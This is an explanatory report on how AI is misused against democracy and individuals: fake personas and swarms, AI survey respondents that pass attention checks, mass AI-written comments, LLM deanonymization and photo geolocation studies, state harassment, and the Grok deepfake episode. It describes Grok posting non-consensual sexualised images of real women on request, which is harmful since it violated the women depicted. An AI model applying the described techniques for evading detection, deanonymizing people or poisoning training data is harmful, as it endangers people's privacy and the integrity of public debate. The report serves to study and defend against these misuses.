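Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a 1 or 2, according to Johnson. The scale is useful because it relies on things outsiders can observe, such as a newspaper article or an official denial. It also discourages people from treating every fake account as a threat to democracy.

But the scale measures how far a story travelled, not how many people read it. An article in a small regional outlet can be rated 4 with a few hundred readers, while Rybar's post with 150,000 views counts towards a 3. The rating of 5 depends heavily on one politician's reaction to a news report about a school event. If Poland had then adopted the entry ban, the operation would have reached Category 6, even if Polish politicians had wanted it anyway.

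People who spread propaganda may not be trying to change minds. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren discuss a study of invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They followed the stories from social media into Google searches because they think Russian operations now try mainly to change what people talk about. Searches measure attention better than views do, since someone has to care enough to type the question, but they can't show whether that person believed the story or was checking it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that AI can increase the amount and quality of propaganda, but that its influence on public opinion remains in question.

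Relying on OpenAI's reports is also a problem because the company chooses which cases to publish. The watchdog publication Model Republic investigated Acutus, an anonymous American news site that published 94 articles in under four months and apparently had no human reporters. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore reports that the site's AI agents posed as journalists to get quotes from experts, and that many articles defended the AI industry. Whoever runs it, the site shows that fake newsrooms are not only a foreign tactic. Its links to OpenAI are circumstantial, and the company had not answered questions when the article appeared.

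### What would an AI swarm add?

In all of these cases, people ran the operation and AI helped. Many researchers are more worried about systems that could run most of a campaign themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

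If a city were about to vote on closing a street to cars, an old-fashioned botnet would have 500 accounts post the same slogan at noon. The platform could find them by looking for accounts that behave alike. In a swarm, one persona might be a shopkeeper who has complained about deliveries for months, and another a nurse who worries about ambulances. They would post at different times and in different styles, sometimes about unrelated topics such as football. If residents pointed out that ambulances could still use the street, the agents could switch to arguing about parking within minutes.

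Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger is a manufactured consensus. A crowd can judge better than an expert, but only if its members judge independently. Five hundred agents run by one operator provide no more information than the operator has, yet residents might mistake them for 500 neighbours who reached the same conclusion for different reasons. People could then change their views to fit, or keep quiet because they think they are in the minority.

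Past operations give some reason for doubt. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that human staff limited how quickly the campaign could adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. But the most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans who had little room to move in its direction, a problem that better writing and faster adaptation would not have solved. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities that don't already agree with it. Lasting personas might achieve this, but nobody has shown that they can.

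The paper presents these harms as conditional, and the evidence since then supports that caution. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Their paper, which focuses on Africa, separates four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
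|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the campaign |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Gives many accounts distinct identities that support the same line | Direct the accounts |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, coordinates accounts | Supervise less closely |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | Set the overall aim |

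Most of the cases that OpenAI described in 2026 are at the first level. A few reach the second, probably including the accounts with invented American and immigrant personas, whose operators had ChatGPT write code to automate logins. None clearly reaches the third. The Africa paper treats the fourth as speculative.

Leaked documents suggest that at least one company has been trying to do this. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates durable personas. These documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell, but weaker evidence of what the system could do, and they don't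 establish that it changed anyone's mind.

The lack of observed swarms is only modestly reassuring. Platforms have usually caught fake networks because the accounts behaved too much alike, and the accounts in a successful swarm would behave differently from one another. An operator could also use open-weight models, which OpenAI can't monitor. But a campaign large enough to shift national opinion would have to reach millions of people, which is hard to do for long without leaving traces.

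Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first in Africa, with AI supplying volume and translation while local people supply judgment, cultural knowledge and trusted accounts. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment found no loss of credibility. Models still perform worse in many African languages, which makes fake personas easier to spot. But the software that platforms use to detect fakes also performs worse in these languages, so their speakers aren't necessarily better protected.

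Limited internet access has a similarly mixed effect. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so a swarm could reach only a minority directly. That minority includes many journalists, officials and politicians, who may treat social media as a guide to public opinion. They could mistake a fake majority online for a national one and spread that false impression by radio to people who never saw the posts.

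Swarms might also publish text intended for AI systems rather than people. Schroeder and colleagues discuss the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant for software that collects text to train LLMs. A chatbot that finds the same claim on 200 sites could treat one source as 200. The method would be most useful on subjects with little other coverage, as with the false accusation against James Talarico.

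### Real people who look fake

Once people know that crowds can be fake, they may dismiss real ones. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's movement had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. The claim was attractive because it implied that much of the support for these movements was fake.

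Mistaking real protesters for bots also damages democracy, because the government then ignores its citizens, as it does when it mistakes bots for protesters. Exposing a fake network can make this problem worse if people remember that there were fakes but not how few there were. X removed a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix. Even with a network that large, nobody can judge how much of a debate it distorted without knowing how many real users saw its posts.

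### Fake answers in opinion polls

AI agents could distort polls as well as social media, even though a pollster chooses a sample and asks everyone the same questions. Many polls now recruit from online panels that anyone can join to earn small payments. A pollster may not know that a panel contains AI agents, whereas officials who simulate a survey with an LLM know that the answers are artificial.

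Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI survey respondent to test how serious the problem could be. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), published in PNAS, he gave the agent a profile that included age, education and politics. The agent read each question, answered in character and remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

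Pollsters use attention checks to catch careless or automated answers, for instance by telling people to choose "strongly disagree" for one item. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Westwood also gave it tasks that an LLM can do easily but hardly any person can, such as reciting a long document word for word. The agent responded as if it couldn't do them either.

He then examined seven national polls from the end of the 2024 presidential campaign. Adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Each answer cost about five cents.

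A few fake respondents can change who leads a close poll. Suppose that in a poll of 1,500 people, 735 choose candidate A and 705 choose candidate B, so A leads by 49% to 47%. Adding 31 fake respondents who all choose B would cost $1.55 and put B ahead by 736 to 735. Even fewer may be needed because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample, such as young men without a degree. If each fake respondent claims to belong to a group whose answers count three times, 11 are enough.

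The result is less alarming than it first appears. A two-point lead in a poll of this size is well within the margin of error, so a careful reader would have called the race a tie both before and after the attack. To turn A's two-point lead into an eight-point lead for B, the attacker would need about 163 fake answers, or roughly one in ten of the total. Changing an average of 20 polls would take similar success in most of them. The risk is greater for questions that appear in only one poll, especially about small groups, because there are no other results to compare.

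Money is probably a more common motive than politics. If a survey pays $1.50 and an automated answer costs five cents, someone can make a profit by enrolling hundreds of agents. Even if that person didn't care who was ahead, the agents' answers would still pull the results towards what the model treats as typical of the people it imitates.

Recruiting at random is a good defense against fake poll respondents. The Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random and invites residents by post, so nobody can volunteer for its panel, and an attacker can't sign up 50 agents. A panel member could still let an AI agent fill in the questionnaire, but would control only one set of answers. Random recruitment is slower and more expensive, which is why many polls don't use it.

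Westwood tested his agent on his own questionnaire and did not enrol it in a commercial panel. To join an open panel, an attacker may also have to get past checks on devices, locations, phone numbers and payment accounts. The study shows that questions alone can no longer separate people from software, but it does not measure how many AI agents are already answering polls.

Open panels had trouble with false answers before anyone used an LLM to produce them. In a December 2023 poll from an open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. In another Pew test, 12% of respondents under 30 in an open panel claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. These respondents were probably clicking through for the payment, and their errors were big enough to spot. An AI respondent would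 be harder to remove because it would deny having a submarine licence.

### Letters and public comments

Legislators read letters partly as a sign of what voters care about. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real. They emailed about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 US state legislators, on six issues including guns and health care. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an LLM much weaker than today's, wrote the rest. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that the reply rate for the AI-written letters was less than two percentage points lower.

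A reply shows that someone in the office thought the letter deserved an answer, or that the office answers everything, but not that the legislator changed position. Each legislator also received only a few emails, so the experiment tested whether one letter could pass as real, not what happens when 5,000 arrive in a week.

People have already submitted fake comments on regulations at that scale. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in the FCC's net neutrality consultation were fake. The broadband industry had funded a campaign responsible for 8.5 million comments against net neutrality, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million in favour of it under invented names. Neither needed generative AI, so producing enough comments was never the main obstacle to faking public support.

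AI makes fake public comments harder to tell apart from real ones. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. In a later test, people could not tell his comments from human ones any better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done, and it removed his comments.

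A dispute in southern California shows how the problem looks when nobody admits responsibility. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted seven to five against rules to reduce sales of gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that opponents had used CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written.

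The evidence doesn't show that fake comments decided the vote. Three denials show that some comments were false, but not how many. The rules also had real opponents, including people worried about the cost of new appliances, and board members may have made up their minds for other reasons. But if the 7-to-5 vote was close enough for the number of comments to matter, the board needed to know whether they came from 20,000 people or from one campaign, and it couldn't tell.

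Similar tactics appear in covert foreign operations. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's future prime minister proposed emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from accounts in the names of invented foreign residents. OpenAI reports that the model refused to help. A later status report suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help, but did not establish that anyone sent the emails.

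An AI-written letter can come from a real person who holds the opinion it expresses and chooses to send it. For example, a British service called Objector charges £45 to examine a planning application and draft an objection for someone who lives nearby. Such help may allow people who write poorly or can't afford a planning consultant to take part for the first time. Rejecting every letter that an AI detector flags would silence these people and still let through a campaign that pays humans to write under false names.

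Counting letters is a fair measure of support only if a separate person agreed to each one, and officials can't tell that from the text. This may not matter when they are weighing arguments instead of counting supporters. American agencies must respond to the significant points in public comments but don't have to follow the majority, so a good objection carries the same legal weight whether one person makes it or 10,000 do. A flood of AI-written comments still takes up staff time and can make staff miss an objection that only one person raised. Elected boards and legislators, by contrast, have good reason to care how many voters agree.

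## Can AI identify an anonymous person and work out private facts?

Some real people have good reasons to write under invented names. Suppose a nurse uses a pseudonym to complain on a forum about dangerous staffing at her hospital. She never names the hospital, but over two years she mentions her city, her work with premature babies, her training in Ireland and her twins. An AI agent can now search for someone like her for a few dollars. In one test, an agent correctly named two-thirds of the people it looked for, though they were probably easier to find than she would be.

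### Why pseudonyms used to protect people

Remarks that each fit thousands of people can together fit only one. For example, an anonymous nurse might mention her city, her work with premature babies, her training in Ireland and her twins. If her country has 700,000 nurses and 1 in 50 of them live in her city, 14,000 remain. If 1 in 40 of those work with premature babies, 350 remain, and if 1 in 50 of that group trained in Ireland, seven remain. She is probably the only one of the seven with twins.

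Identifying an anonymous forum user used to take hours. An investigator might have to read two years of posts, pick out the few useful remarks and check them against public records, so hardly anyone was worth the effort. Computers could do the matching only when the data came in neat tables. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could link "anonymous" Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb, but their method didn't work on ordinary text such as forum posts.

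LLMs can identify anonymous people from their posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts clues from a person's posts, finds candidates, compares them, and gives a name only if its confidence is high enough. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but LLMs have made the work cheaper. An agent that searched the web cost between $1 and $4 per person.

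### Precision and recall

To score such a system, researchers need to know who the anonymous people are. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and had an LLM remove names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest.

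Recall is the share of findable people the system identifies correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. A system that answers only when its confidence is very high will have higher precision and lower recall.

The researchers also ran larger tests without web search. In one, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among 89,000 Hacker News users. At 90% precision, the system found 55% of the accounts, while an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. In another, they split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and asked the system to match them. At 99% precision, it matched about a third of the users, while the older method matched almost none.

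The paper's headline figure is 68% recall at 90% precision. A system that good, run on 10,000 accounts that all have a true match, would identify 6,800 people correctly. Those would be 90% of its answers, so it would give about 7,560 names in total, and about 760 would be wrong.

### The wrong person

A person wrongly named by an AI system is likely to resemble the real author, perhaps with the same job in the same city, because the system looks for those similarities. The resemblance also makes the mistake believable. If a nurse writes anonymous posts and the hospital manager receives the name of another nurse in the same unit, the second nurse can deny writing them, but the real author would probably deny it too. The wrongly named nurse may have no way to clear herself except by finding out who wrote the posts.

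The proportion of wrong names also depends on how many of the accounts can be matched. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 10,000 authors are among the candidates, and that the system wrongly names someone for 5% of the other 9,000. It would give 680 correct names and about 526 wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 90% to 56%.

An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky because it assumes the system would misidentify at most about one in a million unmatched accounts, and the test included only about 5,000.

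### Are people who hide harder to find?

Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about work than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. Their hardest test used only what people had written about films in different Reddit communities, and recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. Recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

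In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether newer models could identify people from 822 interviews with names and other direct identifiers removed. An LLM had written the interviews, basing them on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups, two of which used open-weight models, identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training.

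But the LLM wrote these interviews from the subjects' own web pages, so the clues were certain to be online. Identification rates for real interviews are much lower. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed, and Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of them, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, but all 33 had described their past research, which anyone can compare with published papers. The true rates could be higher, since nobody can confirm a match unless the participant acknowledges it. For now, a typical person who talks about work in general terms seems hard to identify, unlike someone with an unusual public career.

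An agent may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more, along with one named or numbered list and one anonymous list. One person appeared in both. Depending on the kind of clue, Claude 4.5 picked out that person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, and GPT-5 in none to five. The lists had only ten records each, so identifying people in real files would be harder, but the result means an analyst could expose someone by accident.

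### Private facts without a name

A person's age, politics or neighbourhood can be sensitive even if the attacker never learns their name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", the price of karak, a spiced tea, and watching the Asian Games after school in 2010. A reader could place the writer in Doha and estimate their age at 28 to 33. The age is less certain than the place, because a six-year-old could also have watched the Games after school.

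Most such facts can be inferred only by combining several posts. For *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional social media users whose posts revealed 781 private facts, nearly two-thirds of them spread across more than one post. A model that read only the text inferred 34% of the facts at some level of detail. An agent that also examined the photographs, kept track of its guesses and checked them against other posts inferred 71%. This is a generous standard, since naming the right city counts even if the fact was a street address.

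*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could tell Republicans from Democrats by their non-political writing. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on a debating site, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics, while posts about sport or music were much less so. The Reddit users' comments had earned approval in strongly partisan communities, so less committed voters would probably be harder to classify.

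*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether models could profile people from the advertisements they were shown. The best model put 41% of users in the right age bracket, about twice the baseline rate, but models and human judges both struggled to infer income.

Models can also work out where someone took a photograph. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures in California, including staged selfies near homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was within 564 metres of the true location for 20% of the pictures, compared with 6% for ordinary people who could search the internet. Californian privacy law uses that distance as its limit for "precise" location. A circle that size can contain hundreds of homes, but it greatly narrows the search for someone who knows what the front door looks like. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal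 Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) measured 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media, but poor accuracy on generic street scenes.

Posting very little protects people only partly. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access could predict survey participants' characteristics from their usernames with reasonable accuracy. But for accounts with little activity, the models' guesses may reflect gender and political biases, so someone who rarely posts may still be profiled, but incorrectly.

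### Who is most exposed

An employer trying to identify a whistleblower already knows roughly where to look. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision rose from 55% with 89,000 candidates to 82% with 100 and 90% with ten. A hospital that suspects one of its 100 neonatal nurses therefore has an easier search than a stranger. The comparison isn't exact, because nurses on one unit resemble each other more than 100 random forum users do, but the hospital also has shift records that no outsider could search.

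An abuse survivor faces a similar problem. A former partner knows her name and wants to find her new account, and the LinkedIn test likewise started with names and searched for accounts. He also knows her habits, friends and family stories, whereas the researchers' systems had only public information, so their results may understate this danger.

Dissidents can reveal less by writing about politics and leaving out their own lives, but a government may have records to compare with even a few clues. Journalists' sources can't fully control what identifies them, because the journalist decides which details to publish. Colleagues may immediately recognise "an engineer who joined the project in its second year".

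### Defences

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews. They chose only interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, which is why the first figure is so high.

| Defence | People identified, average across 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing phrases that a specially trained model marks as risky | 35% |
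| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

Organisations commonly mask names when they release text, but this does little to prevent identification here. In 85% of the interviews, at least one of the set-ups still identified the person after masking. The clues are mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a date. *Beyond PII* (2025) makes the same point about tools that remove personal details from what people type into chatbots. These tools can delete a city's name but often leave in a landmark that identifies the city.

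False details work better, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful, since changing an interviewee's profession to protect them may ruin the study.

The privacy instruction had the lowest average, but it is the easiest defence for an attacker to avoid, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. When models obeyed and withheld the name, they had still found it in 37% of cases and described the person in detail in 58%. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction greatly reduced accidental identification, from 77% of cases to 7% for Claude 4.5, with little loss in the quality of its work. The instruction therefore seems useful for preventing accidental identification, but not for stopping determined attackers.

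AI companies could try to refuse requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop their method, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that platforms limit automated collection and bulk downloads of posts. That would make it harder to search thousands of accounts, but it would give less protection to a person whom someone has already singled out. They did not test either measure.

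Defences for photographs are no stronger. Luo and colleagues tried five, including a safety filter that rated the requests as safe and blurring that removed only some clues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes another, which alters a picture so that location software places it in a distant region. This can protect new pictures, but not unaltered copies already online.

The film results suggest that users are much harder to trace if they keep a separate account for each subject and repeat few details between accounts. If the nurse did this, though, nobody on the forum would get to know her, and readers would have less reason to believe her.

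Old posts remain a problem even for people who are careful now. Using web search, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Even if the nurse deletes her account, anyone who has saved her posts can try again with a later model.

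## How is AI used to harass, silence and defraud individuals?

Someone who has found a critic may then try to frighten, discredit or impersonate that person. In the fullest documented case, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on a harassment programme, which the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI described the reports' contents in February 2026.

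### "Cyber special operations"

The status reports describe a large organisation. According to the user, 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of fake accounts, posted on more than 300 foreign platforms and used over 100 tactics. Operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. They also forged US county court documents and sent them to a social media company, hoping it would remove a dissident's content, but did not complete the attempt.

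All of this comes from one ChatGPT account, as CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out, and its user had reasons to impress superiors. OpenAI's investigators therefore looked for public traces. The user described spreading false news that the activist Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023. The user also named a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and the name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. The programme almost certainly exists, but the user's claims are the only evidence for the story about immigration officials.

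In October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up complaints about living costs and immigration, and direct public anger at American tariffs instead of China. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own computers.

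Almost nobody saw the campaign's posts. OpenAI found its hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, and in YouTube videos. The most popular video had four views and the most popular Pixiv meme had 108, while the posts on X typically got no reaction. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so some more successful posts may have disappeared before anyone looked. Takaichi later won a landslide election. The wider programme also drew little public response. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

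### Pressure without an audience

A campaign against a dissident can work by frightening the dissident, even if nobody else sees it, whereas a campaign against a politician has to reach voters. The user described more than 50 fake accounts that attacked one pro-Taiwan account on X and sent its owner terrorist images in private messages.

Other tactics exploit a platform's moderators and its rules against abuse to suppress the target. To silence a critic named Hui Bo, the operators reportedly posted abuse under his tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts with his name and picture, so that searches for him would turn up the fakes. OpenAI could not confirm who had complained, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and several impostor accounts appeared in search results.

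Online threats are also more frightening when the sender can act on them offline. The user wrote about officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Someone living safely in Canada may still stop posting to protect their parents in China.

In OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure and that institutional capacity is a better one. She seems right about likes and retweets, but the number of staff measures effort, and an organisation of hundreds can still be ineffective. It would be more useful to know how many targets lost their accounts, posted less or gave up. The user claimed successes of each kind. Three of the targeted accounts that OpenAI checked were still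 active at the end of November, though people who had given up would be harder to find.

AI's part in the programme was fairly small. The user mentioned the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the use of AI to monitor, profile, translate and write. Some of the false complaints included fake screenshots made with AI as evidence. In 2023, American prosecutors had already charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign that used fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad.

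Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese user, possibly a state contractor, who planned mass complaints against Uyghur journalists living abroad. In another case it describes, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used Claude to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. Before AI, an impostor would have needed to know the activist well, or at least be able to write like him.

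Outside researchers have little independent evidence about such cases. In October 2026, three researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, published *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, an analysis of AI and the repression of exiles. All of its cases came from Anthropic's report.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation that never happened. Making one used to require some skill and many pictures of the target. Now anyone can upload a single holiday photo to a "nudify" app, which replaces the clothed body with a plausible naked one.

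The figures for young people look worse than the 2.2% of adults who reported being victims in the ten-country survey. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child protection organisation, about 6% of those aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. UNICEF estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the previous year. As with the adult survey, the true numbers could well be higher.

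The best-known targets of sexual deepfakes used to be celebrities. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for these videos until it closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Apps extended the practice to classmates and colleagues, but people still had to find an app and then share the pictures, until a large social network removed both steps in the last days of 2025.

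### The Grok scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A new feature let users reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok's account to alter it. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly, where the women could see them.

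Three groups estimated how much of this was sexual. Conger and colleagues had AI models classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated 65%, or about three million, but its count included men and children. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* covered 20,000 images, mostly from the week before the surge. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in about 43% of the images, close to Conger and colleagues' figure.

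These estimates count sexual images without measuring consent. Some images may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The campaign group's study also counted an image as sexual if the person was wearing a swimsuit. The estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain because it is scaled up from only 101 images in the sample. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be between roughly 18,500 and 27,500.

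Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on an image of the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

X limited image creation to some paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly refused requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards, and its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the Grok platform.

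Official consequences have been slower. Several countries banned Grok within weeks, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January and still listed it as open in October, in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Union's investigation was also undecided in early December, when its ban on nudification tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its services that never mentioned Grok. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

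Stopping Grok would not have ended the trade in sexualized images on X. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that this trade goes far beyond one chatbot, and quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

### Women in public life

A sexual deepfake can do harm even when nobody is deceived. Everyone who saw Grok's pictures on X could tell that a chatbot had made them, because they came from the chatbot's account, but the women in them still had to see themselves undressed in front of their colleagues and followers. Labelling a fake speech as AI-made might neutralise it, because most political deepfakes work by deceiving people, but a label does very little to reduce the harm of a sexual deepfake.

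Politicians are obvious targets because photographs of them are easy to find. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, searched deepfake sites for members of the US Congress and found material depicting 26 of them. Twenty-five were women, about one in six of the women in Congress, compared with one of the nearly 400 men.

Timing can make the damage worse. In April 2022, about three weeks before a Northern Ireland Assembly election, a pornographic video that supposedly showed the candidate Cara Hunter circulated on WhatsApp. She won her seat by 14 votes. Hunter has called the video a deepfake, though footage of a woman who looked like her would have done the same damage.

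Journalists face similar attacks. The Indian reporter Rana Ayyub was the target of a pornographic deepfake in 2018, after she criticised the ruling party's supporters. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online. In a survey of more than 600 women published by UN Women in 2025, nearly one in four of the activists, journalists and human rights defenders who had faced online abuse said some of it involved AI. The women chose to take part, so the figure can't be applied to all women in these roles.

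The larger effect might be on women who never enter politics. A student who has seen what happened to Hunter might decide against standing for the local council. This effect is hard to measure because nobody has a list of people who considered running and changed their minds. It is also hard to attribute to deepfakes, since women in politics received rape threats and sexual insults long before deepfakes existed. Interviews with women who declined an invitation to stand would be a better source than another count of images.

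### Fraud on an industrial scale

Unlike a sexual deepfake, fraud requires the victim to cooperate by sending money. OpenAI's investigators divide a typical scam into three stages: making contact (the ping), creating a strong emotion such as love or fear (the zing), and extracting the payment (the sting).

A network that OpenAI believes was based in Cambodia used AI at every step of a scam. It advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pushing him to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. The managers had ChatGPT compile daily reports listing how much they expected to take from each victim in the final payment.

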